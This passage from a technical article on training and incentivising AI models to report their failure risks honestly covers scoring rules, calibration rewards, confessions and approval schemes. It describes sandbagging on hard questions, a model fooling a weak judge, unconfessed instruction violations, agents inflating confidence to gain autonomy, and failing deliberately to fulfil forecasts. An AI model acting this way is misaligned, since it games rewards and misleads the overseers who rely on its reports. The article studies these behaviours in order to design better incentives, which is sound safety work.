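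This could happen when a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A guess then never scores lower than "I don't know", and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in the training keeps that confidence accurate. Developers can change the reward to include confidence, as the next section describes.

It is unclear how much post-training contributed to the errors in the tests above, because those tests used post-trained models and did not compare them with earlier versions. Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but that conclusion rests largely on the dubious figure for GPT-5.2.

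Hu and colleagues also describe a gap between what models state and how they behave. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure but fail to produce heads at that rate when it simulates the coin. An agent's stated chance of taking a harmful action could differ from its actual rate in the same way. If the evaluator can run the agent many times, it is safer to count how often it takes the action than to rely on its stated estimate.

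### Why the errors point in opposite directions

The base rates explain much of the contrast. A forecast can be at most 1.5 percentage points too low for an event with a probability of 1.5%, and at most 22 points too high for a failure with a probability of 78%. A model that gave both events a 30% probability would overestimate the first and underestimate the second. This fits the Freeciv results, where the models also gave near-certain events probabilities that were much too low.

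Selection probably contributes to the errors in both cases. Lee and colleagues chose events because they were rare, and SWE-bench Pro consists of tasks that most current agents fail, so a model whose expectations came from easier programming work would be too optimistic about it. But selection is a weaker excuse for the agents than for the Freeciv forecasters, because an agent reviewing a finished patch had good evidence about whether it would work. Kaddour and colleagues also didn't pick out the failures afterwards, since their averages cover all 100 tasks.

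The type of question matters too. Lorenz and Fritz asked for a success rate over a whole benchmark and supplied the results of similar agents. Kaddour and colleagues asked about a single task and gave no track record. These differences could explain why the estimates in Lorenz and Fritz were so much better, even if models are no worse at judging themselves than at judging others.

None of these experiments tested an agent's estimate of its own rare failures, such as deleting the wrong files once in 1,000 runs. An agent that always claims a 95% chance of success would overstate that risk by a factor of fifty, yet be overconfident on SWE-bench Pro. Agents therefore may not always understate their own failures. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask the same model about its own failures and another agent's, with true failure rates matched at levels such as 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Until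 someone does this, an evaluator should give the model a track record to work from and correct its estimates separately for each kind of question.

None of the experiments scored a model's reported expected shortfall either. The quantile forecasts in ForecastBench-Sim came closest but went no higher than the 95th percentile. The replays would make such a test straightforward, because a researcher could ask each model for a quantile and an expected shortfall, then compute the expected joint score from all 1,000 outcomes.

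## Training models with scores for honest risk reports

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not depend on the model's confidence q (its stated probability of being correct), so training does nothing to keep q accurate.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model receives

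c − (q − c)².

This is a reward, so higher is better. With full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. With zero confidence, both earn 0. Reporting a success probability of q is the same as reporting a failure probability of 1 − q, and both get the same Brier score, so the reward also encourages honest failure probabilities.

### Rewarding accuracy and honesty together

Rewarding a model only for forecasting whether its answers are correct can teach it to give wrong answers, because a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained a small language model on the Brier score alone, then on the logarithmic score alone, and both times its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

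Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward doesn't have this problem. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model's best confidence is q = p, because the Brier score is proper. Its expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct.

The theorem covers other scores too. Let S(q, c) be a proper score and λ the payment for a correct answer, so that the reward is λc − S(q, c). The result holds if and only if

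S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ for every q between 0 and 1.

The condition requires a correct answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2q, so λ = 1 is enough. Any bounded proper score satisfies the condition if λ is large enough. The logarithmic score doesn't satisfy it for any λ, because the left side is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero.

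This condition still allows the scores that punish understated risk hardest. Damani and colleagues describe it as a requirement that the score be bounded, but it limits only the penalty for a correct answer that the model gave with almost no confidence. An evaluator can let S(q, 0), the penalty for a wrong answer that the model was nearly certain about, go to infinity. This is the penalty for understating a failure probability.

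Tan and colleagues make this precise for rewards of any form. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that the pair rewards both accuracy and honest confidence if and only if it meets two conditions:

- f′(q)/(1 − q) and −g′(q)/q are equal, and their common value w(q) is never negative.
- As q approaches zero, f(q) is at least as large as g(q).

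The function w is the weight function that every proper score for a probability has. If w is positive everywhere, honesty is the only optimum. With the plain reward of 1 or 0, w is zero, so honesty ties with other reports. The second condition concerns only zero confidence because f rises with confidence and g falls, so the gap between them is narrowest there.

One reward that passes is a hybrid with f(q) = q and g(q) = q + log(1 − q). Its weight is 1/(1 − q), where 1 − q is the stated failure probability, so for rare failures it behaves almost exactly like the logarithmic score. Steeper weights, such as those Parulekar and Liu suggest for catastrophic risks, can also pass, but the rewards then vary even more from run to run.

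The table shows an honest model's expected reward under four reward functions. "Double Brier" is c − 2(q − c)², and "log" is c minus the logarithmic score.

| True chance of being correct | Brier | Double Brier | Log | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

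Under the log reward, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being correct does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating a confidence near zero. Under double Brier, the threshold is 50%. A model could therefore deliberately fail hard questions while still trying on easy ones, and a developer who watched only overall accuracy might not notice.

Tan and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs to make certain questions harder. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21% with the plain correctness reward, 20% with Brier, 10% with double Brier and 2% with log. On the easiest, it was 63%, 63%, 53% and 20%, respectively. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The two faulty rewards, double Brier and log, reduced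 accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but did little harm on the original HotpotQA. A faulty reward that does little harm on one dataset may therefore still do serious harm on another.

A sound reward can still train a model badly. The hybrid did about as well as the other rewards on three datasets, but on the easier problems in the difficult mathematics set its accuracy was 33%, compared with 53% for the plain reward. Tan and colleagues also had success with a weakened logarithmic score, which they divided by 5.3 and restricted to confidences above about 0.5%. Those changes are enough to satisfy the condition, and accuracy held up on every dataset. They also capped confidence at the top of the scale, but the condition doesn't require this, so a developer could let the model report arbitrarily small failure probabilities.

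### How much calibration improves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with their Brier reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards for the group. The resulting model's binned calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model they trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

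Much of this improvement comes from learning how often the model is right overall. A model that stated 62.1% for every HotpotQA answer would have a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, and the correctness-only model scored 0.37. On six datasets outside the training data, the trained model's calibration error was 0.21, much better than the correctness-only model's 0.46 but too high for anyone to treat the stated numbers as accurate.

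The reward seems to account for most of the gain. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. A separate model they trained to predict whether answers were correct did almost as well as the model trained with the Brier reward, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. A separate model is therefore a reasonable alternative for a developer who can run two models.

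None of this involved rare failures, since the models got more than a third of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Because the Brier score barely responds to errors in probabilities near zero, a developer who cares about rare failures has good reason to prefer a weight like the hybrid's.

### Training the confidence statement directly

Reinforcement learning tells a model only how well the number it happened to state turned out. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use more of the information in each example. After the model has answered, they read off the probability uᵢ that it gives to stating each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. They then compute

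u₀(c − 0)² + u₁(c − 0.01)² + … + u₁₀₀(c − 1)²

and adjust the model to reduce this sum. They prove that its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being correct. If that chance is 66.7%, the model should always state 67%. The loss applies to the statement of confidence and doesn't reward the choice of answer, so it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

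Averaged over five datasets, ConfTuner reduced calibration error from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. Whole percentages are too coarse for rare failures, however. If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing, it is 99.9% likely to succeed, so the best confidence it can state is 100%, which reports no risk. A developer would have to add levels such as 99.9% and 99.99%.

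### Agents that predict the outcome of a whole task

When an agent works over many steps, a developer may want to know early whether the attempt will fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step, the probability q that its attempt would succeed. In each round of training, the agent attempted four tasks six times each. Every step earned credit for the attempt's success, plus 1 − (q − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Like the Trajectory Proper Score, this score compares every report with the final outcome.

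Hathidara tried four versions of the reward on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The binned calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still succeeded in about 20% of attempts. Hathidara points out that much of the gain again came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Stating 5.7% at every step would give a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

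The agents did get better at ranking their chances of success, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps. They may have learned which tasks they usually fail, or how to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. To distinguish these explanations, Hathidara compared average confidence across tasks, then compared confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task.

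| AUROC over the first three steps on ALFWorld | Before training | After training (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The gain is in ranking between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. A likely reason is that when all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers the agent's confidence on that task but doesn't distinguish between the attempts. The gain also appeared at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, where the AUROC over all attempts rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The evidence is fairly thin, because only one of the four versions improved the ranking between tasks by a statistically significant amount, and Hathidara trained each version only once.

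The result was different on TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. AUROC between attempts at the same game rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but it did not improve over whole attempts. Every attempt starts from the same text, so the agent's confidence at the first step must have depended on the action it had just chosen. An operator could use this kind of confidence to decide which tasks to give an agent, but the ALFWorld results suggest it would be a poor guide to when to interrupt one.

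The reward in the TextWorld experiment, and in two of the four ALFWorld versions, also included a bonus of 0.4q(1 − q) to keep the confidence q away from 0 and 1. The other two ALFWorld versions instead rewarded confidence far from the average for the same task. Either bonus makes the reward improper. On TextWorld, an agent whose true chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4. If it is certain to succeed, it does best by stating 86%, which implies a 14% chance of failure. Hathidara studied agents that usually fail, where this matters less, but no agent that learned from this reward could report a rare failure accurately.

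### What training on expected shortfall would take

A model that reports expected shortfall has to produce two numbers, the quantile v and the expected shortfall e. The developer can use the joint score for these numbers as the training loss. If a network computes the numbers directly, the developer can train it by gradient descent on the score. If a language model writes them as text, the developer can use the negative of the score as a reward.

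The main difficulty is that the useful information comes from very few runs. In the running example, the true pair is (0, 24). Suppose the model currently reports (0, 12). The slope of the logarithmic penalty in e is (e − Z)/e², and training lowers e when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. The slope is 0.083 for a harmless run, −1.3 for a loss of 10 and −13.8 for a loss of 100. The average slope is −0.083, so training raises e in the long run, but the 97% of runs that are harmless push the report further from the truth.

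With batches of 32 runs, about 63% of updates would lower an estimate that is already half what it should be. With 2,048 runs, the batch size Damani and colleagues used, about one update in a thousand would do so. An agent that fails a hundred times less often would need batches roughly a hundred times larger for the same reliability.

GRPO normally divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which would make the model much more likely to understate risk. Suppose the model writes several candidate reports before a run, and the developer scores them all against that run's outcome. Lower reports score slightly better after a harmless run, while higher reports score much better after a loss of 100. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences about the same size, so the harmless runs, which are more common, have more influence on training and push the reports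 too low. Giving a prize to whoever most often has the lowest penalty creates the same problem. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out the division.

If the model that reports the risk also does the task, the joint score rewards it for being safer, because an honest reporter's expected logarithmic penalty is 1 + log(expected shortfall). By contrast, the Brier score alone rewards certain failure as much as certain success. With the joint score, the developer would still need a separate reward for doing the task, because an agent that does nothing also causes no losses.

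### A working precedent in finance

Researchers in finance already train networks on the joint score. A trading agent chooses actions over many periods, and a second network, called the critic, estimates the risk of the costs still to come. Earlier methods estimated that risk by simulating many possible next steps from every state the agent visited, which is slow. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) replaced these simulations with a strictly consistent score. The critic can then learn from one observed next step per state, just as a network can learn a mean by minimising squared error.

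In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, Zhang and Godin (2026) applied this to an agent that reduces the risk of having sold a one-year option on four bank stocks. Following Coache and colleagues, they used one network to estimate the quantile and another to estimate how far the expected shortfall exceeds it. The second network's output can't be negative, so the estimated expected shortfall is never below the quantile.

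In a comparison of six members of the Fissler–Ziegel class at levels from 92.5% to 99%, the logarithmic score and a fractional power gave the most accurate estimates when there were enough extreme losses to learn from. When such losses were very scarce, training was more stable with scores whose function H levels off for large values, because these scores respond less to errors when the estimates are large. This is a reason to reconsider using the logarithmic score by default for very rare failures.

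Two of their adjustments would probably carry over to AI systems. When training the trading agent, they multiplied the batch size by 1/(1 − a), or 100 at the 99% level, because only outcomes beyond the quantile affect the agent's update. They also subtracted a constant from the critic's estimates when these were large, and added it back afterwards, because the logarithmic score is very flat at large values. Without this shift, training was unstable or failed.

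At each step, the critic takes the expected shortfall of the next step's expected shortfall, so that a plan that is best at the start remains best later. The result can be far larger than the expected shortfall of the total loss, which is what an evaluator would ask for. Suppose a task goes wrong at its first stage with probability 0.05, and if it does, the second stage loses 100 with probability 0.05. The 95% expected shortfall of the total loss is 0.0025 × 100/0.05 = 5. The step-by-step figure is 100, because the second stage has an expected shortfall of 100 if the first goes wrong, and those cases make up the worst 5% of first-stage outcomes. An evaluator who wants to compare reports with whole-run losses should train on whole-run losses.

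These critics are also a limited precedent for honest risk reports. A critic is a separate network trained only to minimise the score, whereas a language model that writes a risk report may also have learned to please its readers.

### Confessions

Another way to train for honesty is to reward a model for admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that the model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the confession for honesty, and that grade doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

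OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model complied, so it failed to confess a larger share of its violations.

The reward model has no ground truth about whether the model misbehaved, so a convincing lie could in principle get full marks. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually score higher because it is easier than lying. Suppose the reward model accepts a false denial half the time. A model that cheated on a programming test can point to the line of code where it did so, and if the reward model accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing scores higher on average.

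In one experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained a model on writing tasks with strict word counts, using a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the true count was. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but the confessions still became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

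A proper score compares a stated probability with what happened, so nobody has to judge whether the reporter was sincere, and a theorem shows that honesty is optimal. The reward for a confession instead depends on how well a judge evaluates the evidence that a past action usually leaves. Barak and colleagues hypothesize that honesty has an advantage in confessions, but that advantage doesn't extend to risk reports, because writing "0.1%" is as easy as writing "1%" and a transcript contains nothing that would show a judge which is right.

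Most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake. Confessions are therefore least reliable for accidental failures, which are a large part of what a tail-risk report should cover.

The separation of rewards is still worth adopting. If a developer applied the calibration reward only to the model's statement of confidence and the correctness reward only to its answer, the model would gain nothing by deliberately answering wrong, and even the full logarithmic score would be safe to use.

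If a developer scored risk reports against the model's own confessions, a model that had stated a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule would receive a large penalty for admitting that it broke one. The developer would therefore need another way to establish what happened, even though confessions reveal failures that nobody else recorded.

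## When decisions or outcomes depend on the report

A proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy only for a reporter that cares about nothing except the score. An agent that states its chance of failure usually has more at stake, because the evaluator will use the number to decide whether to let it act. A developer's risk figures may determine whether it can release a model, or what it pays for insurance. A report can also change the risk it describes, since people who read a warning may take precautions.

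### Permission to act as a second reward

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent that wants approval for an action. The agent privately knows p, the probability that the action will succeed, and states a confidence r. The evaluator announces in advance an approval rule q(r), which is the probability of approving an agent that states r. Approval is worth γ to the agent, and β is the weight it puts on its accuracy score. With the Brier score, and leaving out the part of the penalty that the agent can't affect, the agent maximizes

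γ q(r) − β(r − p)².

The agent's choice depends only on the ratio γ/β. If approval didn't depend on the report, the best report would be r = p. But if approval becomes more likely as r rises, exaggerating by a small amount d loses the agent βd² and gains it an amount proportional to d through the higher chance of approval. For small enough d the gain is larger than the loss, so the agent always benefits from some exaggeration.

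An evaluator could keep the distortion simple by making q linear, such as q(r) = r. Every agent then overstates its confidence by γ/(2β), except where the report would exceed 1, and the evaluator can subtract that amount. But a linear q leads to poor decisions. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the evaluator, a failure is worth −19, and refusing approval is worth 0. The evaluator then wants to approve all agents with a success probability above 0.95 and reject the rest, but under q(r) = r an agent that succeeds half the time is approved about half the time.

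Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule is optimal if some agents are above the required probability, others are below it, and approval isn't worth too much to them. A good rule has to rise sharply somewhere, which distorts some reports much more than others. The evaluator's own best rule therefore makes the reports inaccurate.

### A bar that allows for exaggeration

The evaluator can still make the right decisions by setting the approval threshold above the success probability it needs. Suppose it needs a probability of 0.95 and the ratio γ/β is 0.0016. Exaggerating by d is worthwhile if it secures approval and d² is less than 0.0016, so agents will exaggerate by up to 0.04. If the evaluator approved every report of at least 0.95, agents with a true probability as low as 0.91 would report 0.95 and be approved. With the threshold at 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.99, agents respond as follows:

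| True success probability | Cost of stating 0.99 (approval is worth 0.0016) | Best report | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0081 | 0.90 | No |
| 0.94 | 0.0025 | 0.94 | No |
| 0.96 | 0.0009 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.995 | none needed | 0.995 | Yes |

Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve. It is the report at which an agent with exactly the required probability would lose as much by exaggerating as it would gain from approval. They prove that if the reserve exists, approving every report at or above it separates agents perfectly under any strictly proper score. The evaluator doesn't need to know how common unsafe agents are.

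Setting the bar does require knowing γ/β, which depends on how the agent was trained. If the true ratio is 0.0064 instead of 0.0016, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.08, and those that succeed only 91% of the time can pass the bar of 0.99. If the ratio is 0.0004, safe agents whose probability of success is between 0.95 and 0.97 will fail it.

In this example, an approval probability that rises linearly from 0 at a report of 0.97 to 1 at 0.99 sorts agents as well as a sharp cutoff does. This is the gentlest slope that works as well, but a slightly gentler one does little harm because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope.

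Someone who reads a report of 0.99 under this scheme learns only that the true probability is between 0.95 and 0.99. That is enough to decide on approval, but not for an insurer to set a premium or an operator to compare several approved agents. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the evaluator could restore honest reports by charging the agent exactly γ for approval, which cancels the prize. This wouldn't improve the approval decisions, though, and an agent whose rewards were fixed in training may have nothing to pay with.

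The model also assumes that the evaluator scores every report, including those of agents it refuses. In practice, a refused action often has no outcome. If refused agents receive no penalty, many good agents will prefer refusal, because even an honest report of 0.95 carries an expected Brier penalty of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The evaluator can correct this by adding a flat bonus of 0.0475β to every approved agent's score, which moves the cutoff back to 0.95. Agents that expect refusal then have no reason to report accurately, so an evaluator who wants accurate reports from them too has to run the refused actions on an isolated copy of the system.

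### Why the Brier score fails at rare-failure thresholds

No report can exceed 1, so the reserve exists only if γ/β is at most (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025. If the required success probability is 0.999, γ/β can be at most (0.001)², so the value of approval can be at most a millionth of the penalty for a failure after a report of certain success. It is hard to imagine an agent or developer that cares so little about getting permission to act.

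Lovén and Tarkoma's fallback for ratios above the ceiling is to approve only agents that state certain success, and to approve those only some of the time. This lowers the expected gain from exaggerating until it equals the penalty. With a required probability of 0.999 and a ratio of 0.0016, every approved agent would be safe enough, but the evaluator could approve only one in 1,600 of those that state certain success.

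The logarithmic score has no such ceiling, because a failure after a report of certain success incurs an infinite penalty. With the same required probability and a ratio of 0.0016 (now in nats), the evaluator should approve agents that state a failure probability of at most 0.00008, or about one in 12,400. If the ratio rises to 0.01, this maximum falls to about one in 60 million. All agents with true failure probabilities between that figure and one in 1,000 would then state the same number, so the report would secure approval but give the evaluator almost no information about the risk.

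The penalties are at least more reasonable in size. At those two bars, the penalty for a failure is about 5,900 and 1,800 times the value of approval, rather than a million times or more under the Brier score. For comparison, a plain fine for failing after approval would have to be 1,000 times the value of approval to deter an agent that fails more than once in 1,000 runs.

Any score whose weight grows at least as fast as 1/t as the stated failure probability t approaches zero also avoids the ceiling. The hybrid training reward in the previous section is an example. Software that prevents stated probabilities from going below 0.001 restores the ceiling, because no agent could then state a probability low enough to meet a bar of 0.00008. A developer who controls the training can also lower γ/β by rewarding accuracy more or permission less.

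These design results cover a single probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so they don't apply to a quantile reported with an expected shortfall. Part of the argument does extend to the logarithmic joint penalty if approval depends only on the stated expected shortfall e. The reporter then still has no reason to misstate the quantile. If the true expected shortfall is 24, stating a lower e adds

log(e/24) + 24/e − 1

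to the expected penalty. If approval is worth 0.1 on this scale, a reporter at 24 would go as low as 15.8 to get it. An evaluator who can tolerate an expected shortfall of 24 should therefore approve reports of at most 15.8. If approval also depended on the quantile, the reporter might shade both numbers, and this simple calculation would no longer be enough.

### The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma

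An agent can often choose its action as well as its report. Suppose an evaluator lets an agent act alone if it states at least a 95% chance of success. The agent has to move a database, and the best method works 90% of the time. A more cautious method works 99% of the time but leaves some of the job undone. The agent could use the best method, honestly state 90%, and then have to ask a human. It could use the best method, claim 95%, and act alone. Or it could use the cautious method, honestly state 99%, and act alone.

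*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent in this position can have any two of maximum helpfulness, exact calibration and full autonomy, but not all three. The agent's payoff is an accuracy score plus, if the evaluator approves the task, the task's value. The theorem requires that the agent can't do some tasks reliably and that the evaluator refuses to approve them. It also assumes that the evaluator commits to the approval rule first, that each decision stands alone, and that one probability can summarize the agent's private information.

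The theorem is about exact maxima, so it allows an agent to come close to the maximum on all three. Lovén and colleagues call this a structural trade-off, not a catastrophic failure. It is worrying because an agent can become miscalibrated without scheming. They prove that, for a broad class of ways an agent might randomize its reports, ordinary reinforcement learning with the Brier score and a reward for autonomy moves the agent away from calibrated reports.

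Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, in which they generated several candidate responses and kept the one with the highest combined reward. The results supported all five of their hypotheses and were replicated on two more families of open models. The effects were large, although they note that one of their estimators exaggerates the largest. Because the experiment supplies the reward for autonomy, it shows what such a reward selects for but can't show how much existing agents value acting alone.

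One option is to have one model do the task and another, which gains nothing from approval, state the risk. Damani and colleagues' separate confidence model did almost as well as their combined one. However, if the two are copies of the same model, the second may still favour the first.

### Reports that change the outcome

Proper scores also assume that the report doesn't affect what happens. Forecasts that do affect it are called performative. Suppose an agent would fail on 10% of runs if nobody supervised it, and operators add supervision in proportion to the stated failure probability p, so that the actual probability becomes

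f(p) = 0.10 − 0.5p.

An accurate report must match the risk that remains after people react to it, so it is a fixed point of f. Here the fixed point is 6.7%, because f(0.067) is about 0.067.

Under the Brier score, reporting the fixed point has an expected penalty of 0.062. Reporting 17.5% reduces the expected penalty to 0.039, even though the actual failure probability then falls to 1.25%. Alarming the operators makes failure so unlikely that the outcome becomes easier to predict, which lowers the reporter's penalty by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

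Even a small effect of the report on the outcome can badly distort a report of a rare failure. Suppose the actual risk is f(p) = 0.0012 − 0.02p when the system reports p, so that each extra percentage point in the report lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points. The report with the best expected Brier score is then 1.1%, when the actual risk is 0.1%. The logarithmic score does much better here, with a best report of 0.135% when the actual risk is 0.117%.

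A strictly proper score can also favour one accurate report over another. Suppose a warning of near-certain failure makes the operator take away the agent's tools, which causes the agent to fail. If 10% and 99% are both fixed points, meaning that each is accurate once the operator has responded to it, their expected Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.0099. The reporter therefore does best by reporting 99%, even though that report brings about the failure.

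Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that the reports with the best expected scores are generally not fixed points. The reason is visible in the slope of the expected penalty. With L₁(p) and L₀(p) as the penalties when a failure does and doesn't happen, and w(p) as the weight function, the slope is

w(p)(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(L₁(p) − L₀(p)).

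The first term is zero at a fixed point. The second is the reporter's gain or loss from changing the chance of failure, and it usually isn't zero there.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the report's influence is bounded, some scores bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired. One such score uses w(p) = K e^(−Kp) and penalties that differ by e^(−Kp). The best report then differs from the resulting risk by |f′(p)|/K. With K = 100, the reporter in the first example states 7%, and the actual risk is 6.5%. But the weight falls by almost two thirds with each percentage point, so this score barely rewards accuracy about risks above a few per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no such scores exist for predictions with more than two outcomes, so no general fix exists for whole loss distributions.

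A model that predicts its own failures has the most direct influence on the outcome, because it can fail on purpose to make its forecast come true. The Brier score can give it an incentive to do so, but a large enough reward for success removes that incentive, as in the training rewards of the previous section. The joint score for expected shortfall doesn't create this incentive.

### What audits can restore

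An auditor who reruns the agent on isolated copies can score one report against n outcomes instead of one, which multiplies β by n. With a required success probability of 0.999 and a single-run ratio of 0.0016, the Brier score needs at least 1,600 scored runs before a reserve exists. With 6,400 runs, the bar is 0.9995. The auditor can also check a random share of reports and raise the stakes to match. If one report in a hundred is audited, each audit counts a hundred times as much.

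Instead of scoring reports, the evaluator could fine agents that an audit finds to have exaggerated. Suppose the evaluator requires a success probability of 0.99, and an agent whose probability is 0.95 claims to meet it. An audit that tests 110 runs and flags any agent with four or more failures catches this agent 81% of the time. It wrongly flags an honest agent with a probability of 0.99 about 2.5% of the time. If the evaluator audits a tenth of reports, a fine of at least 12.4 times the value of approval deters the false claim. At that fine, the honest agent loses on average about 3% of the value of approval to mistaken fines. Smaller exaggerations are harder to deter, because the same audit catches an agent with a probability of 0.98 only 18% of the time.

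For performative reports, the evaluator can seal a random sample so that operators never see them, and score only those. The sealed reports can't affect the outcome, so the reporter scores best by stating the risk if no precautions are taken, which is 10% in the first example. Sealing is acceptable only where nobody needs the warning. If an evaluator sealed a correct forecast that a database would be deleted, operators wouldn't get the warning in time to prevent it, so these runs should also use isolated copies.

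Audits may work better when the evaluator and the agent interact repeatedly, since the evaluator can threaten to withdraw approval later. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that this threat would lower the effective value of approval obtained dishonestly, but they leave the analysis open.

### Contracts that price reported risk

If an insurer covers an agent's failures in full and charges a premium proportional to the reported risk, the developer has an incentive to report zero risk. The insurer can weaken this incentive by offering a menu of contracts in which a lower premium comes with a larger deductible, the part of a loss that the developer pays itself.

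The Brier score is already such a menu. A developer that states p pays p² if nothing fails and (1 − p)² if something does. That is the same as a premium of p² plus a deductible of 1 − 2p. In units of $1 million, a developer with a true failure probability of 1% could choose among these contracts:

| Stated risk | Premium | Deductible | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
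| 1% | $100 | $980,000 | $9,900 |
| 5% | $2,500 | $900,000 | $11,500 |

The honest contract is the cheapest by $100. The insurer can add the same flat fee to every contract without changing which one the developer chooses, as long as the developer still buys insurance.

The joint score for a quantile and an expected shortfall also works as a contract. If the logarithmic penalty is scaled by half a unit of loss for the agent in the running example, the honest report of (0, 24) means a fixed charge of 1.59 and paying 42% of every loss. Reporting (0, 12) lowers the fixed charge to 1.24 but raises the share to 83%. The honest report costs 2.09 on average, and the other costs 2.24. An insurer could therefore set prices by expected shortfall without having to trust the developer to report it honestly.

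Both menus fail if the developer can't pay. Suppose it would go bankrupt after losing $500,000. Every contract in the first menu with a stated risk below 25% then has the same effective deductible, so the developer does best by picking the one with the lowest premium, which is the contract for zero risk. Severe AI failures could easily cost more than a small developer owns, so the insurer would need the money set aside in advance. A risk-averse developer may also overstate its risk to get a smaller deductible. If a regulator or customer treats cheap insurance as proof of safety, the contract brings back the approval problem.

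### Developers' published risk reports

AI developers already publish assessments of severe risks. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, it described the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. In August, the brokerage Webull reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as low, with less confidence than before.

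Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the misalignment rating with eight main claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", that severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Nobody could have scored these claims as worded. A proper score needs a number, and "very unlikely" might mean 5% to one reader and 0.1% to another. The change from "very low" to "low" could mean the risk doubled or rose tenfold. A score also needs an observable outcome by a fixed date. Hidden misalignment may never come to light, and six months without a catastrophe hardly distinguishes a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. The claims about expected harm would also need a unit of loss.

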